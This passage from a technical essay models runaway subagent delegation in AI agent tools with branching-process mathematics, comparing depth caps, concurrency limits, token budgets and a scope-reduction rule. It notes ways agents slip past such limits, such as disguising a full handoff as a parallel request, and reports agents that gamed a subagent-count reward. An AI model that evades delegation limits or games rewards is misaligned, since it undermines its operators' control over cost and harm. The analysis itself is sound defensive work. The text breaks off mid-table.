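A run that costs far more than the user expected may contain a tree that keeps growing, but it can also have a simpler cause. The root may start a great many helpers at once, or a single agent may repeat the same work over and over. The earlier tree of 364 agents, in which every agent starts three children until a depth cap intervenes, can serve as a comparison:

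| Pattern | Agents at each depth | Children per agent, by depth |
|---|---|---|
| One wide burst | 1, 363 | 363, then 0 |
| One agent looping | 1 | 0 |
| Recursion up to a cap | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 | 3 at every depth above the cap |

All three could cost the same if the looping agent makes as many model calls as the 364 agents in the other runs. Only the recursive run needs a branching ratio above one to explain it. The wide burst may create an alarming number of helpers, but it stops growing after one generation. A rule against nested delegation would stop the recursive run early but have no effect on the other two.

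A root that restarts the same failing helper 363 times has the same fan-out as a root that starts 363 helpers at once. Start times distinguish the two cases, because each retry starts only after the previous attempt ends.

The Codex job with 1,917 paid requests, described earlier, was a burst of plain model calls, so its bill did not depend on the branching ratio. The 1,772 subagents in the example from Lumer and colleagues would also form a burst, but an intended one. Quine's agent that renewed itself nine times while reading a long text is a small, deliberate example of the loop. In the OpenAI evaluation where agents coordinated through a message board, they recruited others that were already running, which fits none of the three patterns.

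Developers restrict nesting to prevent true recursion. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* gives uncontrolled spawning as a reason for limiting depth and branching. This precaution does not show how often agents would spawn without limit if developers removed the restrictions.

A large recursive tree does not prove that the ratio is above one. If each agent starts three children with probability 0.3, the ratio is 0.9 and every tree eventually dies out, but about one tree in fifty still reaches 100 agents. An operator running 1,000 such sessions a day would see about 20 trees of that size. To tell whether the ratio is above one, the operator would need to pool all the sessions and estimate it by generation, as described earlier.

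## Where does the Galton-Watson model fail for delegating agents?

The Galton-Watson model assumes that every agent draws its number of children from the same distribution, independently of other agents and of the size of the tree. Delegating agents violate every part of this assumption. In some cases a modified model still has a threshold, but it applies to a quantity other than the average number of children. In others the tree shrinks while it is small and grows once it is large, so no single ratio describes it.

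### Tasks shrink as agents divide them

A subtask is usually smaller than the task it came from, so agents deeper in the tree have less reason to delegate. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for agents that run on small language models, makes this an explicit rule. The software scores each task's complexity from five weighted factors, and an agent starts subagents, one per subtask, only if the score reaches a threshold.

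Agents can also learn to match the tree to the task. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trained agents on crafting puzzles, in which making an item may first require making its ingredients. Easy puzzles had two or three levels of ingredients and hard ones had seven to nine, and the depth of successful trees closely followed the number of levels. On questions about long transcripts, nearly all successful trees stopped at depth one, because the root cut the text into chunks and each child read one.

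A Galton-Watson process in a varying environment allows the offspring distribution to differ between depths. If m₀ is the average number of children for the root, m₁ for agents at depth one, and so on, the expected size of generation k is the product

m₀ × m₁ × … × mₖ₋₁

Suppose agents at depths zero to three spawn an average of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 subagents each, and agents at depth four never delegate. The expected generation sizes are then 1, 4, 8, 4 and 0.4, for a total of 17.4 agents. Applying the root's average of 4 at every depth would give an expected total of 341 agents by depth four.

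Such a tree must end if the product of its generations' averages tends to zero, but it can also end when every average is above one. Suppose the average in generation k is 1 + 1/k², which gives 2, 1.25, 1.11, 1.06 and so on. The product never exceeds about 3.7, so the expected size of each generation stays small, and if the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, this means that some generation eventually has no children. Morand (2024), in *Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, notes that the general conditions for extinction involve the spread of the number of children as well as its average.

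Delegation doesn't always make tasks smaller. In *LCM*, a paper on a memory system for coding agents, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) point out that an agent may hand its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, which then does the same. Each agent then has exactly one child, and the chain never ends. To delegate in their system, a subagent must therefore state which work it hands off and which it keeps, and the software rejects the request if the subagent keeps nothing.

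Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this rule ensures delegation will end, even without a depth limit, and they saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. But an agent that keeps only 1% of its task satisfies the rule, and half of the work would still remain after 69 such handoffs. The software also relies on the agent's own description of what it keeps, and the rule does not apply when an agent splits its work among parallel subagents.

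Overlap between subtasks can make a tree very large even if every subtask is smaller than its parent's task. Suppose a task covers 1,024 files, and each agent starts four subagents unless it has only one file. If each subagent gets a quarter of its parent's files, the tree ends at depth five with 1,365 agents. If the subtasks overlap and each subagent gets half of its parent's files, the tree ends at depth ten with about 1.4 million agents. Both trees have a branching ratio of four at every depth except the last.

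### Agents in one session share a model, a prompt and a task

If one agent in a session delegates readily, the others probably do too, because they usually have the same model and similar instructions. In Venkatesh and Cui's experiments, for example, all agents in a run used the same language model, prompt and tools. Wang assumes independent agents when deriving a threshold, but proves the paper's main bound on total risk without that assumption.

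Suppose agents have a branching ratio of 2 in 10% of sessions and 0.3 in the other 90%. The average over sessions is 0.47, which looks safely subcritical, but trees in a tenth of the sessions can grow without limit. With a Poisson number of children, about 80% of the trees in those sessions never die out, or 8% of all trees. The expected sizes reveal the problem only after the first generation:

| Generation | Expected agents per session | Ratio to the previous generation |
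|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 1.99 |

The ratio rises with depth because the deeper generations consist almost entirely of agents from the supercritical sessions. Shrinking tasks make the ratio fall with depth. If both effects are present, they can partly cancel, and a roughly constant ratio at every depth would then be misleading. The remedy is to give each kind of session its own branching ratio and compare each ratio with the threshold.

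Children can also behave like their parents. A parent might copy its own instructions into the message for each child, or write new ones. *Survival in locally and globally changing environments* (Schinazi, 2016) analyses a model in which a child keeps its parent's offspring distribution with probability 1 − r and otherwise gets a new one at random. If agents with a given distribution have m children each on average, then on average m(1 − r) of those children keep it, so the group sharing that distribution can grow forever on its own if m(1 − r) is above one.

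Even if no single family can last, the tree may survive by producing new families. Suppose the average of each new offspring distribution is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. The overall average is then 0.75, but Schinazi's formulas show that the tree can still grow forever if fewer than about 41% of children get new instructions. A habit of delegating broadly would then spread mainly because agents with that habit have more children to pass it on to.

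### Conditions can change for a whole generation

Agents at the same depth often run at the same time, so a slow search service or a change at the model provider may affect all of them together. This dependence makes extinction more likely.

Suppose the agents in each generation have an average of either 3 or 0.2 children, with equal probability and independently of earlier generations. The overall average is 1.6, so the expected size of generation k is 1.6ᵏ. But the tree is certain to die out, because the two kinds of generation occur about equally often in the long run, and one of each multiplies the number of agents by an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

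The relevant threshold applies to the average of the logarithm of m, because growth over several generations is a product:

(ln 3 + ln 0.2)/2 ≈ −0.26

Smith and Wilkinson proved in 1969 that extinction is certain if this average is zero or negative, as Schinazi recounts. If it is positive, the tree can grow forever, as long as generations in which almost nobody has children are rare enough. Morand notes that Athreya and Karlin later extended the test to cases where each generation's conditions depend on those of earlier generations.

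The expected size at generation 20 is about 12,000 agents, but about 87% of that comes from the one run in 5,000 in which at least 18 of the 20 generations had the high average.

Extinction can still take a long time. *On the survival of a class of subcritical branching processes* (2013) explains that probabilists divide such processes into further classes. This example is weakly subcritical, meaning that survival depends on moderately lucky conditions. Its chance of survival eventually falls by only about 2% per generation.

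Total outages, in which no agent in a generation can start children, have a much stronger effect. If each generation has even a 1% chance of one, the tree eventually dies out, no matter how many children each agent has in other generations.

Schinazi's results allow a direct comparison of the ways in which agents can share an average. In each case below, averages are equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum:

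| How agents get their average | The tree can grow forever if the overall mean exceeds |
|---|---|
| Children keep their parent's average, with rare changes | 0.5 |
| Every agent has the overall mean | 1 |
| Each generation gets a new shared average | 1.36 |

An operator who knows only that agents have 0.9 children on average, or 1.2, therefore can't tell whether their trees can keep growing.

### Running agents compete for capacity

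In a Galton-Watson process, an agent in a tree of 1,000 has as many children on average as an agent working alone. Real agents often share a limited resource. In Claude Code, for instance, subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, according to Anthropic.

*Linking Population-Size-Dependent and Controlled Branching Processes* (Braunsteins, Hautphenne and Kerlidis, 2023) compares two models that allow for this. In a size-dependent process, the offspring distribution changes with the current number of members, z, so the branching ratio becomes a function m(z). This fits agents that start fewer children when responses are slow. In a controlled process, the distribution stays the same but only some members may reproduce, which fits a queue that lets only some agents continue.

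Both models can have a carrying capacity K, a size below which the population tends to grow and above which it tends to shrink. In an example from *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (2014), each member splits into two with probability K/(K + z) and otherwise leaves no children, so

m(z) = 2K/(K + z)

With a capacity of 100, the ratio is nearly two in a small population, exactly one at 100 members and about 0.67 at 200. Braunsteins and colleagues simulated a process with the same averages. The population rose quickly from ten members to about 100 and stayed near that level for the rest of the 1,000 generations.

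Extinction is certain in such a process, even though the ratio starts at almost two. But the time it takes usually grows exponentially with the capacity, so an operator would see a population that persists without exploding. An analyst who measured the ratio during this plateau would get a value close to one, whatever its starting value. This is another reason a ratio near one is weak evidence of a critical process.

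A carrying capacity describes a rate limit better than it describes a fixed budget, because a rate limit frees capacity as agents finish, while spent money does not come back. Some systems, such as OpenClaw, also give each subagent that can delegate its own limit on how many children it can run at once. This limit doesn't reduce spawning as the tree grows, although the agents may still share a model provider's rate limit.

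### Parents read results and try again

The model treats each parent's number of children as a single random draw, but a real parent can read its first results before deciding whether to start more agents. How often this happens depends on the task. *Recursive Agent Optimization* reports that agents launched 83.9% of their subagents concurrently in the crafting puzzles, but only 1.6% in a web research test where each step depended on earlier answers.

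Waiting for results does not by itself invalidate the threshold. Suppose a parent starts one child after another until one succeeds, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability s. The parent needs 1/s attempts on average. By Wald's equation, a standard result about random sums, the expected number of grandchildren is the average number of children times the average number of children each of them has, even though the parent uses the results to decide when to stop. Each generation is therefore m times as large as the previous one on average.

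Failures do raise m, however. In the earlier example, an agent splits its task into three with probability 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.6. If parents repeat every failed subtask until it succeeds, and failed agents delegate as readily as successful ones, the ratio becomes 0.6/s:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Branching ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 |

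Agents are equally ready to split a task in every row, so a less reliable tool or model could make a subcritical system supercritical without changing how agents plan their work.

Retries can become self-sustaining if a heavy load causes more failures. Suppose every attempt succeeds while at most 100 agents are running, but half of the attempts time out above that number. The ratio is then 0.6 under light load and 1.2 under heavy load. A generation of 90 agents is followed by about 54, then 32, and the process soon dies out. A generation of 150 is followed by 180, then 216, and the number keeps growing. A burst of user requests could start this growth, which would continue after the burst ended.

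Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, describe the same pattern in large computer systems. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. They regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. Brooker (2021) writes that such failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies, often because of features, such as retries, that were meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

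These outages show that the mechanism occurs in ordinary software, but not how strongly load affects subagents. That matters because growth in the example requires the success rate to fall below 60%. An operator could measure the effect by comparing failure rates in quiet and busy periods, since a branching ratio measured only in quiet periods would miss it.

Training can also create feedback from one run to the next. In one experiment, *Recursive Agent Optimization* rewarded agents for the number of subagents that succeeded. The agents learned to launch many subagents on easy but unnecessary subtasks, the number of launches rose uncontrollably, and success on the actual tasks collapsed after about 40 training steps. Rewarding the share of subagents that succeeded, rather than the number, avoided the problem.

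### Branches can join

Branches of a tree never rejoin after they separate, but the results of delegated work are often combined. In the simplest case, the delegation still forms a tree. In OpenClaw, for example, each parent combines its own children's results before it reports to the agent above, so no agent gains a second parent.

Other systems allow true joins, in which one piece of work can have several parents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats delegation this way, as a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops). Suppose each of 12 agents hands on two pieces of work, and each new agent combines three of them. The 24 handoffs then lead to only eight new agents, so the branching ratio is 2 if we count handoffs but 0.67 if we count agents.

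An analyst can correct for this by dividing each child among its parents, so that an agent with three parents adds a third of a child to each parent's count. This gives the right expected size for the next generation, but the equation for the extinction probability, q = f(q), still doesn't apply, because it requires branches to die out independently, and branches with common descendants don't.

Reuse has a similar effect but becomes more common as the tree grows. Suppose a project has 500 files, and each agent handles one file and requests results for an average of 1.5 others, chosen at random. If a file already has an agent, the parent uses that agent's result instead of starting a new agent. Early on, almost every request starts a new agent, so the ratio is about 1.5. Once a third of the files have agents, a third of the requests lead to existing agents and the ratio falls to one. If the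 number of requests per agent follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of the trees die out early, and most of the others stop at around 290 agents.

Merges may be too rare to hold back growth. In Venkatesh and Cui's data, delegation and contradiction increased with group size, but merging did not keep up. Triggering extra merges when the imbalance became too large improved performance but did not eliminate the very large cascades. Each group had a fixed number of agents, so the finding concerns growth in the amount of work, not in the number of agents.

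### Agents can know how large the tree is

In a Galton-Watson process, the number of offspring a member has doesn't depend on the total number of members so far. An agent can take that total into account when it spawns subagents, if it knows the total. In OpenClaw, subagents that can delegate have a tool for listing sessions and can check on their children. But in the recursive system that Lumer and colleagues tested, subagents have no access to their parent's context or to their siblings, so they can't adjust to the total unless the software reports it to them.

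Suppose the software gives every agent a count of all agents started so far, and agents stop delegating once the count reaches 100. The branching ratio then depends on this count, which can't fall, so the ratio stays at zero after the count reaches 100. The tree then ends, even if each agent started three children before that. The initial ratio determines only how likely the tree is to reach 100 agents.

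Parallel agents can still overshoot. If 40 agents all read the total as 90 at the same moment and each starts three children, the tree reaches 210 agents. The method also depends on agents following the instruction. The models that Smyth and colleagues tested always obeyed a direct instruction not to delegate, but that is easier to follow than one that depends on a changing number.

### How long does early growth follow the ratio?

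One could accept all of these objections and still defend the branching ratio as a description of early growth, before the tree is large enough to run into any limits. For shared capacity, this defence works well. Bauman, Chigansky and Klebaner (2023), in *An approximation of populations on a habitat with large carrying capacity*, prove that such a population closely follows a fixed transformation of a Galton-Watson process from the very beginning. In the example where members split with probability K/(K + z), the transformation is

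Z ≈ Y/(1 + Y/K)

Here Y is the size under the Galton-Watson process and Z is the actual size. Y is 10% larger than Z when Y reaches a tenth of the capacity, and twice as large when Y reaches the full capacity. With a capacity of 100, Y reaches the full capacity in about seven generations at a ratio of 2 and about 25 at a ratio of 1.2. Claude Code by default allows only three levels of subagents and OpenClaw five, so many trees would stop before the error became serious.

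The defence is much weaker for other violations. The table below extends the early ratio to generation four and compares the result with the expected size in the corrected model:

| Situation | Early ratio | Forecast for generation 4 | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity of 100 agents | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Averages of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 as tasks shrink | 4 | 256 | 0.4 |
| Ratio of 2 in 10% of sessions and 0.3 in the rest | 0.47 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
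| Burst of 150 agents, with more failures above 100 | 0.6 (light load) | 19 | 311 |

Early growth is a good guide when the violation matters only as the tree grows, as with shared capacity or reused agents. It fails for shrinking tasks because the ratio changes from the first generation onwards. The errors in the last two rows are more dangerous because trees that were forecast to die out grow instead.

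The threshold result for branching ratios below one has a version that needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose that, given everything that has happened in the tree so far, every agent's expected number of children is at most c < 1. The expected size of generation k is then at most cᵏ, so the tree must end, even if agents share a prompt or react to each other's results. But the bound has to hold in the worst conditions, such as heavy load or a session in which agents delegate readily, and an average over past sessions can't establish that. An expected number of children above one doesn't similarly guarantee growth. If each generation averages either 3 or 0.2 children per agent, with equal chance, every agent's expected number of children is 1.6, but the tree still dies out.

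## What do limits on depth, width and spending do to growth?

A hard limit on the total number of agents makes infinite growth impossible, whatever the branching ratio. The ratio still affects what matters in practice, which is how large a tree gets before a limit stops it and how often that happens.

Take the earlier rule, in which an agent starts three children with some fixed probability and otherwise works alone. Suppose the software refuses new agents once a tree reaches a set size:

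| Branching ratio | Cap on total agents | Trees that reach the cap | Average tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.02% | 10 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 18% | 22 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | 18% | 180 |

At a branching ratio of 0.9, raising the cap barely changes the average cost, because few trees reach the cap. At 1.2, almost a fifth of trees reach it however high it is, so the cap mostly determines the average cost.

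### Depth caps

Most agent tools limit depth rather than the total. If agents at depth D can't start children and the ratio is m at every depth above that, the expected tree size is

1 + m + m² + … + m^D = (m^(D+1) − 1)/(m − 1)

When m equals one, the sum is simply D + 1.

| Branching ratio | Cap at depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
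| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 225 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 364 | 5.2 billion |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 | 119 trillion |

A shallow depth cap makes the threshold of one much less important. Raising the ratio from 0.9 to 1.2 adds about two agents to the average tree when depth is capped at three, and more than 200 when it is capped at twenty. With three to five levels, whether the ratio is slightly above one matters less to an operator than whether it is three or five.

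A single tree can be far larger than these averages because a depth cap alone doesn't limit width. If each agent starts 20 children with probability 0.06, the ratio is 1.2 and the average tree under a cap at depth five has 9.9 agents, but the largest possible tree has about 3.4 million.

In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent at the limit does the work itself and returns one summary, according to Anthropic. The limit therefore puts more of the work into one context window.

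### Default limits in 2026

Vendors combine depth caps with limits on how many agents run at once. The defaults below come from Anthropic (for Claude Code), OpenClaw, OpenAI (for Codex) and Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* (for Hermes). The last row covers a test feature of OpenAI's API that lets a model start subagents within a single request.

| System | Documentation from | Levels of subagents | Running at once | Total subagents |
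|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| OpenClaw | September 2026 | 5 | 5 children per agent, 8 overall | Not specified |
| Codex | May 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | Not specified |
| Hermes | October 2026 | 1 | 10 | 2 in one-shot runs |
| OpenAI multi-agent interface | November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit |

The Codex values may have changed since. An example configuration that OpenAI published in June still had six threads and one level.

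If every OpenClaw agent above the depth cap starts five children, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. Only eight can run at once, so if each takes five minutes, the tree needs at least 41 hours to finish. This limit on concurrent agents gives the operator time to notice the tree but doesn't make it smaller.

Hermes users can raise the depth cap, but Nous Research warns that three levels with three children per agent can produce 27 agents at the lowest level. Three is the default width that *Harness Engineering* found in the source code. At the October default of ten, the same depth can produce 1,000 agents at the lowest level and 1,111 in total.

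Claude Code's limits changed repeatedly in the summer of 2026:

- **June 8–12:** Anthropic (2026) let subagents start their own, with chains of up to five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".
- **July 17:** Anthropic capped each session at 200 subagents to stop runaway delegation loops.
- **July 21:** It limited running subagents to 20, so that one message could not set off unlimited background agents. It also turned nesting off by default.
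- **July 24:** It turned nesting back on, with three levels.
- **August 7:** It removed the cap of 200, so that long sessions would no longer refuse new agents.

Lowering the depth limit from five levels to three has a large effect only if agents delegate readily. It cuts the average tree from 364 agents to 40 at a branching ratio of three, but only from 4.7 to 3.4 at a ratio of 0.9.

The cap of 200 applied to a whole session, which can contain many separate trees. A user who made 40 requests that each led to five subagents would reach it without any runaway delegation. A cap on each request would still have protected against a single runaway tree without penalising long sessions.

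### Why a limit on running agents doesn't limit the total

An agent limited to five active children can replace each one that finishes, so if it runs for time T and each child takes time d, it can start about 5T/d children in total. OpenClaw stops a subagent after 15 minutes by default, so a subagent whose children each take one minute could start about 75.

A limit on how many subagents can run at once across the whole system also doesn't limit the total over time. Under the limit of three in OpenAI's interface, subagents that work for five minutes each could add up to 864 a day, because the interface has no cap on depth or total number. OpenAI similarly says that Codex's thread limit doesn't remove the cost risk of deeper nesting.

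The effect of a limit also depends on what the software does with a request that exceeds it. If it queues the request, the child starts later but the tree reaches the same size. If it refuses, the parent may do the work itself, which leaves the tree smaller, or try again later. Claude Code refuses and tells the model not to retry. Hermes rejects a batch that exceeds the limit, but the parent can send the same tasks in two smaller batches.

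A queue can also cause deadlock when parents wait for their children. If waiting parents keep their places, eight parents can fill all eight places while their children are still in the queue. No parent can then continue, because each needs a child that can't start. A system with a queue should free a parent's place while the parent waits, or refuse some requests.

Some agents also bypass these limits, so a Claude Code session can run more than 20 agents. Anthropic exempts sessions in its "ultracode" mode from the limit of 20, and resuming a finished subagent takes a place even when none is free. Agents started by a workflow script have separate limits.

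### Dividing a budget among children

A budget can limit the size of the whole tree, but only if children receive part of their parent's budget and not a copy of it. Suppose a root agent has two million tokens and the software enforces three rules:

1. A parent that starts a child transfers some of its unspent tokens to the child and can no longer use them.
2. Every agent must keep at least 20,000 tokens for its own work.
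3. The software refuses to start a child if the parent or the child would have less than that.

Each agent's 20,000 tokens are a separate part of the original two million, so the tree can have at most

2,000,000/20,000 = 100 agents

including the root. The branching ratio does not appear in this calculation. Agents that would start ten children each still can't exceed 100 in total, and the limit holds even if they share a prompt or react to each other's results.

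A limit of 100 agents allows very different trees, from a root with 99 children to a single chain that reaches depth 99. If each agent keeps 20,000 tokens and divides the rest equally among three children, the tree has 40 agents by depth three. Each of the 27 agents at that depth has about 64,000 tokens, enough for itself and two children. If they all start two, the total reaches 94.

The limit of 100 agents doesn't hold if each agent must receive at least 20,000 tokens but can pass nearly all of them on. If reading the task and starting a child uses 1,000 tokens, a chain of handoffs could reach 1,981 agents. The total can also exceed 100 if children use 5,000 tokens each and return the rest. No more than 100 can exist at once, but the parent can keep starting new ones until the total is nearly 400.

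When each subagent gets its own copy of the budget, the total budget grows with the number of subagents. Hermes gives every child a limit of 250 turns, so a tree with 1,110 subagents could take 277,500 turns without any of them exceeding its limit.

A shared pool is simpler than dividing the budget. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that caps the combined tokens of a thread and its subagents. One example lets Codex delegate freely within limits of six threads and 50,000 tokens. When the tokens run out, the parent must build its answer from the work already finished.

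A shared pool of tokens limits total token use directly, but it limits the number of agents only if each agent uses some minimum amount. One branch can also use up the pool before the others have done useful work. Giving each branch its own share prevents this, but one branch can then run out while another has tokens left over. In either case the parent needs a reserve, because reading and combining its children's results also uses tokens.

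A budget also limits only the spending that the software tracks. In the Codex case described earlier, the scripts called OpenAI's paid API directly, so a limit on the session's own tokens would not have stopped them.

### The endless chain at a ratio of one

A rule capping the branching ratio at one would still allow the endless chain described earlier, in which every agent hands its whole task to exactly one child and no agent does the work.

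If each agent has a small chance of doing the task itself and otherwise hands it to one subagent, the chain eventually ends but can be long. With a 1% chance, the branching ratio is 0.99 and the average chain has 100 agents. About one chain in twenty has more than 300. All but the last agent add cost without doing any of the task.

When each agent hands its task to a single child, limits on width don't stop the chain from growing. Limits on the number of running agents don't either if each agent finishes after the handoff, because only one runs at a time. A depth cap stops the chain, and the last agent has to do the work. A divided budget also stops it, but if handoffs use up most of the tokens, little is left for the task.

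### The scope-reduction rule

Ehrlich and Blackman tried to prevent such chains without a depth cap. Their rule, described briefly earlier, is part of Lossless Context Management, a memory system that they published in February 2026 and built into a coding agent called Volt. It works as follows:

1. The root agent starts a subagent in the ordinary way.
2. If that subagent wants to start one of its own, it must fill in two extra fields. One describes the work it hands over, and the other describes the work it keeps.
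3. If it can't name anything that it keeps, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly.
4. Otherwise the new subagent starts, and the same rule applies to it.

Ehrlich and Blackman make three exceptions to the rule. The root agent is exempt because it has no parent. This exemption allows at most one complete handoff, at the top of the chain. Read-only exploration agents are exempt because they can't start subagents. Agents that split their work into parallel tasks are also exempt, on the grounds that siblings don't form a chain.

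The exception for parallel tasks is the most serious, because subagents started in parallel can delegate too. An agent could delegate its whole task alongside a trivial one, which makes the request parallel and avoids the check. If every agent did this, at least one agent at every depth would still have the full task. Volt also has a tool that starts a subagent for each item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no endless recursion there, probably because each level works on smaller units, such as repositories and then the files in each one, though the rule doesn't require this.

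Their report of no runaway delegation is weak evidence that the rule works. The evaluation used OOLONG, a test with questions about long texts, and Volt mostly answered them with a tool that makes a separate model call for each item. Those calls can't start agents, so agents had little opportunity to form long chains. A better test would run the same nested tasks with and without the rule and count how often the software rejected a request.

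### Does a smaller scope mean a smaller task?

Stating a smaller scope does not guarantee a smaller task. A subagent asked to fix a bug could hand over the entire repair and say that it keeps "checking the result". This satisfies the rule because the subagent has named some work that it keeps. But the handoff created the checking, so the child still receives the same repair its parent had, and it can hand that repair over in the same way.

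Even if every child's task is smaller, the chain can be very long when the reductions are tiny, as in the earlier example of an agent that keeps only 1% of its work. Guaranteeing a limit on the chain's length requires a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at each handoff and can't go below zero. If a task covers 20 files and each agent must complete at least one before handing on the rest, the chain has at most 20 agents.

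Software can check a list of files but mostly can't verify a verbal description of scope. Many tasks have no such list. Nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take to find the cause of a failure, and the part an agent delegates may turn out to be larger than the whole task first seemed. A token budget divided among agents can be counted for any task. Because each agent has to keep a minimum number of tokens, delegation must end, though the agents may not finish the work.

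The rule is still useful as a prompt, because an agent that has to state which work it will keep may notice that delegating is pointless. But the rule can also block a sensible handoff, for instance when a subagent on a cheap model finds that the whole task needs a stronger model.

### What each limit bounds and what it can cut off

| Limit | Chain length | Agents at once | Tree size | Cost | Useful work it may cut off |
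|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth cap | Yes | No | No | No | Tasks with many natural levels |
| Active children per agent | No | Only with a depth cap | No | No | Little, but large batches take longer |
| Running agents in the whole system | No | Yes | No | Only the rate of spending | Parallel work, if the software refuses requests |
| Lifetime children per agent | No | Only with a depth cap | Only with a depth cap | No | Long lists and retries |
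| Total agents per request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if each agent's cost has a limit | Helpers needed late in the task |
| Turns or time per agent | No | No | No | Only if tree size has a limit | Long tasks that are making progress |
| Shared token pool | Only if each agent uses a minimum | Only if each agent uses a minimum | Only if each agent uses a minimum | Yes | Whatever remains when the pool is empty |
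| Divided budget with a fixed minimum, no refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Branches whose share is too small |
| Scope-reduction rule | Only if tasks shrink by a fixed amount | No | No | No | Complete handoffs to a better-suited agent |

Capping both depth and the number of children each agent can spawn in its lifetime limits the size of the tree, but often very loosely. Five children per agent and five levels below the root still allow 3,906 agents. A cap on total agents or a divided budget can set a much lower limit while letting the agents choose between a deep tree and a wide one.

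How much a depth cap hurts performance depends on the task. The hardest crafting puzzles in *Recursive Agent Optimization* had seven to nine levels, so Claude Code's default limit of three would force agents to handle several levels in one context window. The cap would not affect a review of separate files, which needs only one level of subagents.

Time limits can stop agents that are working well. Earlier versions of Hermes stopped every child after five minutes, and later after ten. Nous Research says these limits kept killing busy agents, because careful code reviews and large research tasks often take longer. Hermes now checks for progress instead. By default, it interrupts a child after 450 seconds without activity, or 1,200 seconds if the child is waiting for a tool.

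Nous Research's Hermes allows only two subagents in a one-shot run, where the user asks a single question and the program then exits. Nous Research chose this limit because most subagents in benchmark runs of this kind were reviewing the parent's work rather than doing separate parts in parallel, and each had to read the project again. The cap probably removes less useful work here than it would in a long session, though Nous Research hasn't published scores with and without it.

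Limits on individual agents can make the tree larger. If a child runs out of turns, its parent may start a replacement, which may delegate too. In the earlier retry example, a failure rate of 50% doubled the branching ratio from 0.6 to 1.2. Hermes marks a result as cut short when a child reaches its turn limit, so the parent can tell the work is incomplete. The tree doesn't grow if the parent uses the partial result or resumes the same child, but a replacement adds another agent and repeats some of the work.

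## Does the number of children matter, or the number that can act?

Limits on depth, width and spending mostly treat all subagents alike, but subagents differ in how much damage they can do. A subagent that drafts a fix in a disposable copy of a project wastes some computing time at worst, while one that can delete a company's database may do permanent harm. Wang therefore separates agents that only reason in isolation from agents with permission to take irreversible actions, and gives the permitted agents their own branching ratio. In this model, the risk of harm depends only on the permitted agents. The total number of children still determines the cost, and outside the model it can also affect the risk.

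### The ratio for permitted agents

Suppose a permitted agent starts m candidate children on average. Each child begins in isolation and independently receives permission with probability s. The branching ratio for permitted agents is then ms.

With m = 3, this ratio is below one as long as s is below one third. At s = 0.2 the ratio is 0.6, so a tree with a permitted root averages 2.5 permitted agents, regardless of how many isolated agents it also has.

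The same threshold appears in percolation, the study of what stays connected after links disappear at random. If each link in an infinite Galton-Watson tree survives with probability s, an infinite connected piece can remain only if s is above 1/m, where m is the mean number of children per node. *Invasion Percolation on Galton-Watson Trees* (2017) starts from this result.

### The probability of no harm

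Let p be the chance that a permitted agent itself causes harm, and h the chance that nobody in a tree with a permitted root does. Wang assumes that isolated agents can't cause the harm in question and that permitted agents fail independently of each other. The equation for h then takes three steps:

1. The root must cause no harm, which has probability 1 − p.
2. A candidate child adds no harm if it stays isolated (probability 1 − s), or if it gets permission and its own tree is harmless (probability sh). Together these give 1 − s + sh.
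3. The same must hold for every candidate. If f is the generating function of the number of candidates, this has probability f(1 − s + sh), which Wang writes as ψ(h).

Multiplying the first and third probabilities gives

h = (1 − p)ψ(h)

This is the extinction equation with an extra factor of 1 − p, applied to permitted agents only. If the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, so does the number of permitted children, and the equation becomes

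h = (1 − p)e^(−ms(1 − h))

If the equation has several solutions between 0 and 1, h is the largest. The chance of no harm is 1 − p for the root alone, and it decreases to h as more generations are included.

### How harm depends on p

Write x = 1 − h for the probability of harm somewhere in the tree. When x and p are small, the equation is approximately

(1 − ms)x + βx²/2 = p

Here β is the average of K(K − 1), where K is an agent's number of permitted children.

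Below the threshold, the x² term is negligible, so x is about p/(1 − ms). This is p times the expected number of permitted agents, so halving p halves the harm.

At the threshold, the first term disappears and x is about √(2p/β), so making each agent 100 times safer makes the tree only ten times safer.

**Above the threshold**, x does not become small, so the approximation fails. A tree that grows forever has infinitely many permitted agents. If each has the same independent chance of causing harm, one eventually will, however small p is. The probability of harm therefore can't fall below the probability that the permitted agents never die out. The chance of harm goes to zero with p only in trees that die out, because they have finitely many permitted agents.

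Wang solved the equation for Poisson numbers of children at ratios of 0.6, 1 and 1.4. The table adds two ratios closer to the threshold:

| Ratio for permitted agents | Harm at p = 0.005 | Harm at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
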